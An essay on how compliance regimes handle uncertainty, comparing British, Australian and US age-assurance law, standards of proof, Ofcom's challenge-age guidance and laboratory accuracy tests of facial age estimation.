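# Certainty or risk-based assurance: what compliance regimes ask of AI behaviour

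## Yes-or-no verdicts and uncertain facts

A compliance regime is a set of legal duties together with the means of checking and enforcing them, such as licences, inspections, audits and fines. These regimes have long governed factories, medicines and aircraft, and they now apply to artificial intelligence in two ways. Companies use AI to carry out checks that the law requires, for instance to estimate from a face whether a user is a child, and lawmakers have begun to set duties for the behaviour of AI systems themselves. In both settings the authority gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether a company complied or a product is approved. The facts are seldom so certain, because an age estimate has a margin of error and no test programme covers everything that a general-purpose AI model may do once the public has it.

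Lord Hoffmann, then a judge in the UK's highest court, said in the child-protection case *In re B (Children)* (2008) that the law operates "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and ...". A court that has to decide whether something happened may not answer that it might have. If the court remains in doubt, it decides against the side that had to prove the point.

Most regimes require a justified judgement that a risk is low enough, or that the company did enough about it, so a yes-or-no verdict usually doesn't require the company to be certain. Some rules do forbid any failure, and people often confuse the two kinds.

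Ofcom's *Confirmation Decision* (2026) on fapello.com, a website that carried pornography, gives a yes-or-no verdict on duties that are matters of degree. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, found that the site's provider had "failed to comply" and fined it £600,000. The duties called for "proportionate" systems to keep children away from pornography and age checks that are "highly effective". The case was easy because the site had no age check at all for four months of 2025. If the site had used a mediocre check, Ofcom would have had to say how effective a check must be to comply.

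### What a check can get wrong

Ground truth is the fact a check is meant to establish, such as a user's real age. Testers can recruit people whose birth dates are on record and count the check's errors against those dates. In ordinary use, the operator does not know the real age, which is why it runs the check.

An age check can wrongly accept a child (a false acceptance) or wrongly turn away someone who is old enough (a false rejection). Making the check stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so a single accuracy figure is of little use. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 visitors are children, a check that accepts everyone is right 95% of the time but stops no children.

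A person's age is at least a fact with a definite answer. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital against his will, the US Supreme Court contrasted the "specific, knowable facts" of a criminal trial with psychiatric judgements of whether someone is ill and likely to be dangerous. It thought certainty about those judgements was "virtually beyond reach in most situations". Judging whether an AI system is safe seems more like making a psychiatric judgement than checking a birth date, because it requires predicting behaviour in circumstances that have not arisen yet.

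*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023), a report on automated driving, distinguishes three sources of doubt. Specification uncertainty means that nobody has fully defined safe behaviour for every situation the car may meet. Technical uncertainty covers unpredictable performance, including mismatches between the car's model of the road and the actual road. Assurance uncertainty is doubt about whether the evidence in the safety argument is valid and will stay valid as the surroundings change. More road testing helps reduce technical uncertainty, but it cannot determine what the car ought to do when two legitimate aims conflict.

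Burton and McDermid therefore aim for a tolerable residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Deciding how much risk is tolerable is a further problem. They point out that ISO 21448, the road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise without any broken part, requires an argument that unknown dangerous situations are rare enough, but gives no guidance on setting that threshold.

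### Four questions inside "certainty"

The complaint that a regulator "demands certainty" can be about any of four things: what the duty covers, how good the performance must be, how confident one must be in the evidence, and who has to prove the point.

A duty may cover an outcome (no child holds an account), an effort (the platform takes reasonable steps to keep children out) or a process (the company carries out an assessment and keeps a record). Australia's rule on social media accounts for under-16s imposes a duty of effort. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, found that a substantial proportion of under-16s still had accounts three months after the rule took effect. Under an outcome duty, that finding would nearly have settled whether platforms had broken the rule. But eSafety calls the account numbers "not determinative"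 and says that enforcement needs sufficient evidence that a platform did not take reasonable steps. British law imposes a process duty on online services, which had to complete a written assessment of children's access by 16 April 2025. If a provider missed the date, the law treats its service as likely to be accessed by children until the assessment is done, regardless of who actually uses it.

The required level of performance may be given as a number or described only in words, as in Ofcom's "highly effective". Under Australia's guidance, platforms should have "a sufficient level of confidence" about a user's age, and Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians' ages* reported that the guidance sets no legally enforceable standard of accuracy.

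Confidence in the evidence is separate from performance, but the two are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as percentages. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun all day, and past records show that such predictions are right 95% of the time. That figure measures the forecaster's reliability, whereas the prediction itself is about the weather. Similarly, an AI developer may have little confidence in a claim that its system poses no cyber risk, but much more in a claim that the chance of harm above a stated size is below a stated figure.

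The burden of proof, the last of the four, determines which side must support a claim and so loses if that support is missing.

An invented rule shows how freely these can vary. Suppose an age check may pass at most 1% of the children who try it, and the company must show this with 95% confidence. The 1% is the failure rate the rule allows: if 100,000 children try, 1,000 may get through. The 95% is how strong the company's evidence must be. If the company tests the check on 100 children and none pass, it has still not satisfied the rule, because a check that wrongly passes 1% of children would produce the same result more than a third of the time. If it tests 300 children and none pass, it has satisfied the rule, because such a check would produce that result just under 5% of the time.

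The lawmaker could loosen the limit to 5% and raise the confidence to 99%, or do the reverse. It could keep both numbers but make the regulator prove that the check fails, instead of the company prove that it works. Or it could drop the numbers and require only that the company run such a test every year and publish the result. Someone could describe any of these rules as demanding certainty, but each would require something different of the company.

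### What courts mean by proof

The standard of proof is how strongly a claim must be supported before a court or regulator accepts it. The US Supreme Court set out the three main American standards in *Addington*. In an ordinary dispute over money, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely than not to be true. American lawyers call this a preponderance of the evidence, and English lawyers call it the balance of probabilities. To convict someone of a crime, the state must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Clear and convincing evidence is a standard between these two, which American courts use for some allegations of fraud, for deportation and, since *Addington*, for indefinite commitment to a mental hospital. By contrast, English family courts apply the balance of probabilities in care proceedings however serious the allegation, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2009.

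These standards determine how the risk of a wrong verdict is divided between the two sides. In his lecture *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Lord Leggatt (2023), a serving justice of the UK Supreme Court, takes the justification for the criminal standard from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In a civil claim, a wrong verdict is equally unjust to either side, so the law splits the risk about evenly. An operator makes the same trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections. Even the criminal standard does not require certainty. In *Addington*, the court called it a compromise between what is possible to prove and what protects the individual.

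Leggatt's best example of the burden of proof is a shipwreck. The *Popi M* sank in calm weather in the Mediterranean, and her owners claimed on their insurance, suggesting that she had hit a submarine. The insurers blamed wear and tear, which the policy did not cover. The trial judge thought a submarine highly improbable, but he accepted that explanation because he considered the insurers' explanation virtually impossible. The House of Lords reversed him in 1985 because he had overlooked a third option, holding that the owners had not proved their case. Leggatt concludes that the burden of proof exists to decide cases where the evidence is too thin to support a finding either way, and hardly ever to break an exact tie.

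How much evidence supports a claim is a separate matter from how probable the claim is, and Leggatt's own illustration of the difference contains a small error. He imagines a jar of 100 marbles, black and white in unknown numbers. A draw of 20 gives 13 black (65%), and a larger draw of 70 gives 40 black (57%). Leggatt says that the larger draw makes a black majority in the jar better supported but less probable. In fact, it makes a black majority both better supported and more probable. If every mix of colours was equally likely at the start, the chance of a black majority is about 92% after the small draw and about 98% after the large one. Only the share of black marbles in the sample fell. Reading a measured error rate as the confidence in a safety claim is the same mistake.

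These standards of proof set how sure a court must be that somebody broke a rule, not how safe a product must be. If a civil court has to decide whether a company more likely than not exceeded a 1% error limit, the product must still meet that limit, and working 51% of the time is not enough. In a criminal case, the high standard protects the company because the prosecutor must prove the breach beyond reasonable doubt. It does not require the product to be safe beyond reasonable doubt.

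A single trial under British workplace safety law can apply two standards of proof. *Proving the offence*, the Health and Safety Executive's guidance for its enforcement staff, explains that the prosecution must prove the elements of an offence beyond reasonable doubt. However, many duties require an employer to ensure safety only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the accused must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, but only on the balance of probabilities.

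Regulators also have evidence thresholds. Under its *Online safety enforcement guidance*, Ofcom needs "reasonable grounds" to believe there has been a breach before it issues a provisional notice, and must be "satisfied" of the breach before it makes a final decision. It may close a case for insufficient evidence, but this does not certify that the service complies.

This can leave a wide gap in which the same evidence proves neither compliance nor a breach. Suppose that, under the 1% rule, all the available evidence makes it 60% probable that an age check is within the limit. If the company must show before launch that compliance is 95% probable, it may not launch. If the regulator must prove a breach afterwards on the balance of probabilities, it loses, because a breach is only 40% probable.

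### Why regulators seem to want certainty

People have reason to believe that regulators want certainty, because the paperwork is binary. A declaration of conformity has no place to record that a system probably conforms. Barrett and colleagues note that safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to defend a system's safety, usually also have a binary claim at the top, such as that deployment "does not pose unacceptable risk", although in practice nobody can make such a claim unequivocally. A hurried reader will miss that much of the uncertainty is in the word "unacceptable".

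Public language is blunter than the law it describes. Information Age called the Australian rule a "ban" in the same article that explained the duty to take reasonable steps. Statutes can also sound absolute when people quote them in part. The US Occupational Safety and Health Act requires the government to set limits on toxic substances so that "no employee will suffer material impairment of health", but the words "to the extent feasible" come just before that phrase.

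Some regulators have pursued zero risk. In the 1970s the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, presumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless clear proof established a safe level, and set limits as low as industry could feasibly go. On that basis it cut the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million to 1, without first showing a significant risk at 10. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Four justices held that "safe" does not mean "risk-free" and that OSHA had wrongly put the burden of proof on industry. Three of them added that the agency had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, though it needed nothing "approaching scientific certainty". The majority disagreed on the reasons and four justices dissented, so the case is weaker authority than its best-known phrase suggests, but it does show that the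 no-risk policy was real.

Other rules make no allowance for difficulty. HSE tells its staff that the word "shall" in a statute imposes an absolute obligation, and that a defendant cannot plead that compliance was impossible. But the content of the obligation depends on the rest of the wording. In HSE's example, every employee "shall" take reasonable care, and a careful employee can meet that duty even if somebody gets hurt.

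Hindsight is probably the main reason the belief persists. Before an accident, the company has accepted a small residual risk, perhaps with the regulator's knowledge. Afterwards, someone has been hurt, and investigators can usually point to a measure that would have prevented the injury. The court already knows the outcome when the employer has to prove, under section 40, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. HSE's guidance says that the likelihood of the risk matters, including what was reasonably foreseeable, but an engineer who has sat through such a trial may still conclude that only a record of no accidents would have been enough.

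## What the law asks of age checks

Britain, Australia and the United States all have laws that require some online services to keep children out or to handle children's data differently. Age assurance is the general term for any method of verifying or estimating a user's age or age range. None of the laws compared here requires age assurance that never fails, but they word the duty differently, and the wording determines what a service must do when it cannot establish a user's age.

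| Law | Words of the test | What puts the company in breach | A user of unknown age |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act, section 81 (pornography) | Children "not normally able to encounter" it; checks "highly effective" | A weak check, or a site that children can normally get into | Stays out until a check indicates an adult |
| Australia's minimum-age law (social media accounts) | "Reasonable steps" to prevent under-16s having accounts | Failing to take steps that were reasonable | Depends on what it was reasonable to do about the doubt |
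| Texas House Bill 1181 (pornography) | "Reasonable age verification methods" | Not using a method of the kinds the law lists | Stays out until a listed method shows an adult |
| COPPA, the US children's privacy law | "Actual knowledge" that a user is under 13 | Collecting a known child's data without a parent's consent | A general-audience service may treat the user as an adult |

### Britain: "normally able" and "highly effective"

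Section 81 of the Online Safety Act 2023 applies to websites that publish pornography themselves, and a parallel duty covers sites where users upload it. A site must ensure that children are not "normally able" to encounter the pornography, using an age check that is "highly effective" at establishing whether a user is a child. A site with an excellent check can still break the law, for instance if pornography is visible behind the pop-up that asks for the user's age.

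Because the Act says "normally", one child getting past a check does not prove a breach, and the Act sets no number that would. It is also unclear whether "normally" refers to how many children see pornography on a site or how many could if they tried. Suppose a site has few young visitors, but any child could pass its check with a photograph of a parent. Hardly any children see pornography there, but the site probably still fails, since the Act refers to what children are able to do. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, Ofcom fined AVS, which runs pornography sites, £1 million because users could verify their age by uploading an adult's photo, which was too easy for children to exploit.

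The phrase "whether or not" covers mistakes in both directions, since a check that turns away an adult has also got the answer wrong. But the duty about what users can encounter protects only children. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) reflects this by listing criteria that every check should fulfil and, separately, principles that sites should "consider", such as ease of use for adults.

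### Four criteria and no pass mark

The guidance names seven methods that can be highly effective. A site can match a photo ID to a live image of the user, estimate age from a face, or ask the user's bank to confirm that they are over 18. It can accept a credit card, because British issuers lend only to adults, or ask a mobile network whether the user has had the adult-content filter removed. The other two are digital identity services and software that infers age from where else the user has used their email address. Ticking a box does not count, and neither does paying with a debit card, which a child can hold. Using one of the seven methods is not enough, because the site must be able to demonstrate that its whole process is highly effective in practice.

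Ofcom expects the process to meet four criteria:

- **Technical accuracy** is how well the method determines age under laboratory conditions. Ofcom treats this as a minimum, reasoning that a method that does badly in the laboratory will do worse in use.
- **Robustness** is how well it works in actual use, with poor lighting, cheap cameras and children trying to fool it.
- **Reliability** means that the same input produces the same result, and that the evidence behind the result is trustworthy. Sites should keep monitoring machine-learning tools, whose performance may decline as the users become less like the people in the training data.
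- **Fairness** means avoiding bias, such as a face-estimation tool that is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

Ofcom suggests ways to measure technical accuracy but sets no pass mark. A site might measure how often a tool wrongly classes users as over or under 18, or how widely its age estimates are spread. The site should be satisfied that the results show the method can tell children from adults, and record its assessment. It has to decide how low the error rates should be, and Ofcom may later disagree. The site or its supplier may run the tests. Certification under a recognised scheme is helpful evidence but is not conclusive.

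Ofcom does not explain in the guidance why it set no numerical threshold, although companies asked for one when it consulted in 2023 and 2024. The trade publication Biometric Update reported an official as saying that Ofcom meant the guidance to be "flexible, tech-neutral and future-proof" and to leave space for innovation, and that numerical thresholds "may play a role" over time. Ofcom also expects accuracy and testing to keep improving, so a threshold set in January 2025 might soon have looked lenient.

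In the statement that accompanied the guidance, Ofcom said that its approach gives providers "certainty about what action they need to take". But the Age Verification Providers Association, which represents companies that sell these checks, feared that the law would need numbers to avoid legal disputes, Biometric Update reported. The association has a point, because two competent engineers could disagree about whether the same error rates are "highly effective". However, a pass mark for technical accuracy would settle only one of the four criteria. It would not have decided the AVS case, where the problem was that a child could submit someone else's face. Ofcom may be becoming more open to numbers, as Biometric Update described it in 2026 as moving towards measurable performance data and certification.

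Ofcom acknowledges that some children may get round any check. It expects sites to guard against tricks that children can easily access and might reasonably be assumed to use. This makes a duty about outcomes look much like a duty to take reasonable steps. A site that failed to spot an expertly forged passport would presumably not be in breach.

Most of Ofcom's examples of non-compliance are much cruder than that. In one, face estimation accepts a still image of an adult. In another, the site cannot tell whether a credit card or phone number belongs to the person using it. A third site recommends a virtual private network (VPN), which can disguise a user's location, as a way for children to avoid the check. Other examples depend on quantity, such as a check that "routinely fails" or one that allows "a material number of children" through, but Ofcom gives no figure for either phrase.

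Sites must also keep a written record of which checks they use, how they use them and how they took account of privacy law, and must publish a summary. Ofcom wants them to keep old versions for at least three years. The record need not include the result of any individual check and should contain no personal data about users. An investigator can therefore learn from it how the site chose and tested its check, but not which users the check misclassified.

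A site remains responsible for age checks that another company performs. Ofcom allows device makers, app stores or browsers to perform them if both the original check and the method of passing its result to the site are highly effective. In September, Burt (2026) reported in *Aylo's device-level age checks may not meet 'highly-effective' bar* that Ofcom was investigating whether the device-level checks used for Pornhub, which Aylo owns, meet that standard.

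### How the challenge age works

Software that estimates age from a face is least useful near the legal limit, where a small error changes the answer. Ofcom therefore expects any site that uses age estimation to set a challenge age above the legal limit and to require a second check for any user whose estimated age is below it. British shops do the same for alcohol under a scheme called Challenge 25, in which the cashier asks anyone who looks under 25 to prove they are over 18.

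The gap between the legal limit and the challenge age should depend on how far off the software's age estimates can be. In Ofcom's example, tests show a significant risk that the software will misjudge a 17-year-old's age by seven years in either direction. Because it might estimate that a 17-year-old is 24, the site sets the challenge age at 25, seven years above the limit of 18. Users who appear to be over 25 get access without another check. Those who appear younger must use a method that is more accurate for their age group, such as photo ID.

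Suppose, for illustration, that the software's estimates follow a bell curve centred on the person's real age, with a standard deviation of three years, so that about two-thirds of them are within three years of the truth. With a plain cut-off at 18, the software would pass 37% of 17-year-olds. With a challenge age of 25, it would pass only 0.4% of them without a second check, but it would also send 95% of 20-year-olds and 5% of 30-year-olds to that check.

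After that, the quality of the second check matters more than that of the software. If 2% of the 17-year-olds who reach the second check can pass it, perhaps with an older sibling's passport, about 2.4% of all 17-year-olds get in, most of them through the second check. Raising the challenge age to 30 would barely reduce that figure.

### Checks at 16

In June 2026 the UK government said it intended to keep under-16s off social media, again using highly effective checks. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's online safety director, wrote to the government that month that checks at 16 should be technically feasible, but with fewer methods available than at 18. He also asked for regulations "as clear and specific as possible".

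Ofcom's *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026) followed on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Ofcom names four age checks for the UK's under-16 social media ban* that four methods qualify: photo ID matching, bank records, digital identity services and facial age estimation. Ofcom left out credit cards, mobile network checks and email-based checks because they can only prove that someone is at least 18. If a service offered only these checks, it would turn away 16- and 17-year-olds who are entitled to an account.

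Ofcom did not prescribe a single method. Its chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told the BBC that countries with strict rules for pornography sites had found the rules did not work, and that platforms must put in place what they think works for them.

Facial estimation can be wrong by several years around the age of 16, according to Love Ballymena's *UK social media ban* (2026), a local news report on the assessment, so Ofcom recommends a challenge age here too. With the invented figures above, a challenge age seven years over the limit would send 98% of 17-year-olds to a second check. Around 150,000 British 16- and 17-year-olds have neither a passport nor a driving licence, although about 90% of the age group have a bank account. Wrongly turning people away is a bigger problem at 16 than at 18 because people just over 16 have fewer documents.

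Ofcom said that no age check is completely resistant to circumvention, according to VPNLab.io's *Ofcom names four age checks for UK under-16 ban* (2026), and Dawes expects motivated children to try to bypass the restrictions. Ofcom's *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) had already stated in July that no single method or process "eliminates the risk of circumvention". So when Ofcom calls a check highly effective, it cannot mean that the check will stop every child.

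*Childhood first* (2026), a press release from the culture department (DCMS) dated 7 December, announced that ministers would lay the government's regulations before Parliament the next day. From 26 May 2027, the platforms covered must use "highly-effective age checks" to keep out under-16s. The rules cover services that show users other people's posts and have an infinite feed or certain features meant to hold attention, such as likes. Ofcom will publish the list of services in May.

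A platform that removes the features in question will fall outside the rules (Self, 2026, *Under-16s to face social media ban from May 2027*). Anna Sabine, a Liberal Democrat spokesperson, called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and objected that children could still scroll without an account. The government says further regulations, due by May, will deal with features available without an account.

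Those further regulations will also restrict livestreaming by under-16s and their contact with strangers. The restrictions will apply to every service with these features unless the government is satisfied that the features can be managed safely, and DCMS puts "the onus on industry" to show this.

### Australia: reasonable steps

VPNLab.io reports that the British government presents "highly effective" as a tougher standard than Australia's "reasonable steps". It is tougher in one respect, because "highly effective" describes the check, while "reasonable steps" describes the platform's conduct. If even the best available check let many children through, a platform using it could not meet the British standard but might meet the Australian one.

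The Australian duty requires more in another respect. Since December 2025, platforms have had to take reasonable steps to prevent under-16s from *having* accounts, including accounts they opened years ago, so a strict check for new users would not be enough by itself.

In its September 2025 guidance, eSafety recommends a layered approach. A platform can start with the information it already has about an account and ask for more only if the user's age remains in doubt. It should not rely on the ages users state, and it needs the "sufficient level of confidence" mentioned earlier.

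The guidance also warns Australian platforms that verifying every user's age may be unreasonable, especially if they can reliably infer age from data they hold. Someone who opened an account 17 years ago is over 16, so asking them for a passport would give the platform more personal data without protecting any child. The Act itself prohibits platforms from collecting government ID for this purpose unless they also offer a reasonable alternative.

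Australia and Britain differ most over age inference, in which software guesses a user's age from their activity. Meta says its AI looks for signs of age in what people write on their accounts, such as mentions of their school grade or a birthday party. In his June letter, reported by Biometric Update, Griffiths wrote that the Australian evidence "does not yet show" that such models can enforce an under-16 ban effectively while preserving privacy. Ofcom accepts inference for finding under-16s who got past a check, but does not list it as a check at sign-up. The same software could therefore count as a reasonable step in Australia but not as a highly effective check in Britain.

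No Australian court has yet ruled in an enforcement case on what steps are reasonable. Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia set to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, Bloomberg reports*, wrote on 20 October that the communications minister, Anika Wells, expected eSafety to take Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube to the Federal Court. At that point eSafety was using new powers to gather evidence and had not filed a case. The platforms say they are complying, and Meta says it has removed access to more than 750,000 accounts it judged to belong to under-16s. The maximum fine is A$49.5 million.

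ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026) reports that Australia's High Court began hearing two constitutional challenges to the law on 3 November. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues that the law infringes the constitution's implied freedom of political communication. Reddit objects on privacy and political expression grounds, and also argues that its platform does not belong in the same category as the others. The hearing was due to end the next day, and the High Court often takes months to give judgment.

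The High Court could uphold the law without deciding which steps are reasonable. If it struck the law down, the Federal Court would have nothing to enforce. If the law survives and eSafety sues, the Federal Court would have to decide how much the many accounts children still hold should count against a platform, and whether a platform may wait for software to flag a suspicious account instead of checking age at sign-up. It might also have to consider Meta's view, reported by Stanciuc, that a single age signal should come from the phone's operating system or app store. Such a signal might be better policy, but arguing for it would be a weak defence for a platform that could have done more in the meantime.

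eSafety would carry the burden of proof. In Australian civil penalty cases the regulator must prove a breach on the balance of probabilities, and the court takes the gravity of the allegation into account. A platform with mediocre but well-documented measures would therefore have a fair chance of winning, even if it could not prove that its measures were adequate. A judgment would be unlikely to produce an accuracy figure, and it would turn on the technology available at the time.

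### The United States: listed methods and actual knowledge

American states have regulated pornography sites by specifying what kind of age check they must use. Louisiana passed the first of the recent laws in 2022, and Texas followed with House Bill 1181 in 2023. The Texas law applies to sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, and requires "reasonable age verification methods". A site can use digital identification, or a commercial system that relies on government ID or on transactional data such as mortgage and employment records.

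A Texas site does not have to show how often its method fails. It faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day if it breaks the rules, and up to $250,000 more if a minor gets access because of the violation. The extra penalty does not apply if a minor gets past a compliant check. The Texas approach gives companies more certainty than the British test, but it could allow a poor listed method and exclude a better unlisted one.

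The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, argued that the law burdened adults' right to view lawful material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law six to three. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Kagan, dissenting, would have applied strict scrutiny, requiring Texas to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

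Texas therefore did not have to prove that its check inconvenienced adults less than any alternative. The ruling allows states to tolerate false rejections, but it does not determine whether a particular site's check is good enough. It also relies on minors having no right to see this material, so it gives less support to a state that wants age checks for social media, where most posts are lawful for teenagers to read.

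The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a service to obtain a parent's verifiable consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13. This duty applies to services directed to children, and to any other service with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the Act, has told operators of general-audience services that they do not have to investigate their visitors' ages. Such a service usually lacks actual knowledge if it never asks users their age, but it has actual knowledge if it asks for a birth date and a user enters one that makes them 11.

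Suppose a general-audience service has good reason to think there is a 60% chance that a user is under 13. That is arguably not actual knowledge, so the service may go on collecting the user's data. If the user turns out to be 12, a child has gone unprotected. The British pornography rules instead keep out users of uncertain age, so an adult who cannot prove their age loses access. The knowledge test also makes the regulator's job harder, because the regulator has to prove what a company knew as well as what it did. It can use indirect evidence, as it did in its 2019 case against Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, which had received thousands of complaints from parents of under-13s. The company settled for $5.7 million.

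Critics object that the test rewards companies for not checking ages. A service that estimates its users' ages may discover that some are children and take on legal duties as a result, while a competitor that doesn't check avoids those duties. Defenders reply that a service required to find out everyone's age has to collect data from everyone, and that a small website should not be liable for facts it had no way of knowing. This is a good argument for protecting a small forum with no information about its users, but it is much weaker for a large platform that already infers ages to sell advertising.

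Lawmakers have tried to close this gap while keeping the knowledge test. California's consumer privacy law treats a business that "willfully disregards" a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it. COPPA 2.0, a proposed federal revision, would extend the duty to knowledge "fairly implied" by objective circumstances. That would probably cover the company with the 60% estimate only if a court thought 60% was enough. In February 2026 the FTC said it would not bring COPPA cases over data that general-audience services collect solely to check ages, if the services meet certain conditions.

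California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, goes further. Operating systems will ask for the user's age when someone sets up a device, and will send apps a signal giving the user's age range. The Act deems a developer who receives the signal to have actual knowledge of that range. If a parent enters a birth date that puts a child in the wrong range, the law will still treat the developer as knowing that the child is in that range, unless the developer has clear and convincing information to the contrary.

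## How accurate age checks are in tests and in use

Neither Britain nor Australia has set a figure for how often an age check may be wrong, so companies have to decide whether their error rates are low enough. For software that estimates age from a face, they can consult independent laboratory tests. There is much less evidence about how checks perform on live sites, because a site seldom learns a user's real age.

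### Faces in the laboratory

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a continuing public test of facial age estimation. Developers submit their software, and NIST tests it on photographs of people of known age from government records, such as visa applications and police mugshots. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results, and NIST has since tested new software.

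NIST publishes several measures of error. The mean absolute error is the average gap, in years, between estimated and real age. The false positive rate is the share of people of one age whom the software estimates to have reached some higher age. For a site with a challenge age of 25, for example, the relevant rate is the share of 17-year-olds estimated to be 25 or older.

Results on that measure have improved quickly. Biometric Update reported that the first six developers had rates between 4.7% and 35.3% in 2024. By May 2025, the lowest rate was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point, for Dermalog's software, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

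A low mean error doesn't show how often age-estimation software puts people on the wrong side of an age limit. In October 2024, software from the British company Yoti had the lowest mean error of any entry for 13- to 16-year-olds, at 1.88 years, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. The software placed only 57% of them in the right age band. If the limit is 16, even a small error can misclassify someone who has just turned 16.

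Averages also hide differences between groups. Hanaoka and colleagues found that errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. The gaps between groups were narrowing in the software submitted by 2025. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reported that in February 2025 an entry from ROC had the lowest mean error so far for South Asian women, 2.5 years. But a site needs figures for its own software and users. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (July 2026) found that several services relied on their suppliers' demographic tests without seeing the underlying data.

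### A million applicants

The number of people an age check gets wrong depends on who applies as well as on its error rates. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply to a site for over-18s, 10% of them are children, and the check has a false acceptance rate of 1% and a false rejection rate of 5%. Of the 100,000 children, 1,000 get in. The check refuses the other 99,000, along with 45,000 of the 900,000 adults, so 31% of the people it refuses are adults.

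If only 1% of the applicants were children, the same check would let in 100 of them and refuse 49,500 adults. Adults would then make up 83% of those refused, even though the check's error rates were the same.

For the same reason, a site cannot calculate its error rates from its pass rate. On average, 57.8% of the people who completed a check on the services Ofcom studied were classed as adults or as above the challenge age. In the example above, the pass rate would be 85.6%. A site with a pass rate of 58% might have many young visitors, or it might be turning away a lot of adults. Ofcom reasonably advises services to track this rate and investigate if it is unusually high or low.

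Suppose all 100,000 children are 17 and the site uses facial age estimation with a challenge age of 25. At the 1.7% rate from NIST's test, 1,700 would get in without a second check, or between 700 and 2,700 given the margin of error. That rate came from the best software in the May 2025 update, and many sites will use worse software.

The table shows the effect of changing the site's challenge age. Only the 1.7% was measured. The other figures are illustrative and assume that estimates follow a bell curve around the real age, with a standard deviation of about 3.8 years, the spread that fits the 1.7%.

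| Challenge age | 17-year-olds who pass without a second check | 20-year-olds sent to a second check | 30-year-olds sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (no margin) | 40% | 30% | Under 0.1% |
| 21 | 14% | 60% | 0.9% |
| 25 | 1.7% | 91% | 9% |
| 28 | 0.2% | 98% | 30% |

Adults sent to a second check can still get in, but some will have no suitable document or will refuse to show one. If 10% of them do, raising the challenge age from 21 to 25 increases the share of 20-year-olds shut out from 6% to 9%. It also cuts the share of 17-year-olds who get past the software from 14% to 1.7%, which seems a good trade. Raising it again to 28 cuts that share by only another 1.5 points and sends three times as many 30-year-olds to a second check.

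Many services have chosen a lower setting. Ofcom found that the most common challenge age was 21, within a range of 20 to 25, and that about a third of the services using facial estimation had no challenge age. The 14% in the table is rough, because real estimates may not follow a bell curve, but it suggests that a site could buy the best software available and lose much of the benefit by choosing the wrong setting.

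Ofcom concluded in its October assessment that, for an age limit of 16, the challenge age would probably have to be over 18, with photo ID as the likely fallback. Geist (2026) notes in *Ofcom Did the Work Canada Plans to Skip* that even the best software is off by nearly two years for teenagers, so a 15-year-old can easily look 17.

### Australia's technology trial

NIST tests one kind of software on stored photographs. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, which reported in 2025 before the under-16 rule took effect, was much broader. According to the Australian Government, it covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including document checks, estimates from faces and hand movements, and inference from existing data. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the testers assessed privacy, security, usability and bias as well as accuracy, and used draft and published international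 standards as benchmarks.

The Age Assurance Technology Trial is best known for concluding that age assurance can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively", but its detailed findings are more guarded. *Part D* of its report, on age estimation, found that accuracy varied in poor conditions and that Indigenous people were under-represented, a problem vendors were only beginning to address. Identity Week reported that errors on either side of 16 were inevitable and that people wrongly turned away would need another way to prove their age.

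Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, called the headline conclusion aspirational, arguing that it was not true of every technology in the trial and that there were "significant gaps and margins of error". The group has a point about the headline conclusion, but its criticism is largely compatible with the trial's findings, because a technology can be ready to use, provided there is a fallback, and still misjudge the age of many 15- and 16-year-olds.

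The trial was also not meant to approve products. Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part A* describes the trial as neutral on policy and not tied to a specific regulatory regime. It also states that the privacy and security analysis was not deep enough to clear all 48 participants. Calling a product "effective" therefore can't mean that it satisfies the duty to take reasonable steps. A platform could cite the trial as evidence that suitable technology existed, but it would still need evidence about the product it chose and how it used that product.

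### Guessing age from behaviour

Age inference is harder to test than facial age estimation because it depends on how people use a particular service. An outside laboratory can't easily reproduce years of someone's posts, contacts and login times.

OpenAI began rolling out such a system for ChatGPT in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals such as how long an account has existed, the times of day the user is active, and the user's stated age. ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual role play and some other content if the system predicts that a user is under 18, or if OpenAI is "not confident" about the user's age or has incomplete information. An adult can have the restrictions lifted by taking a selfie or, in some countries, by showing ID to Persona, an outside verification company.

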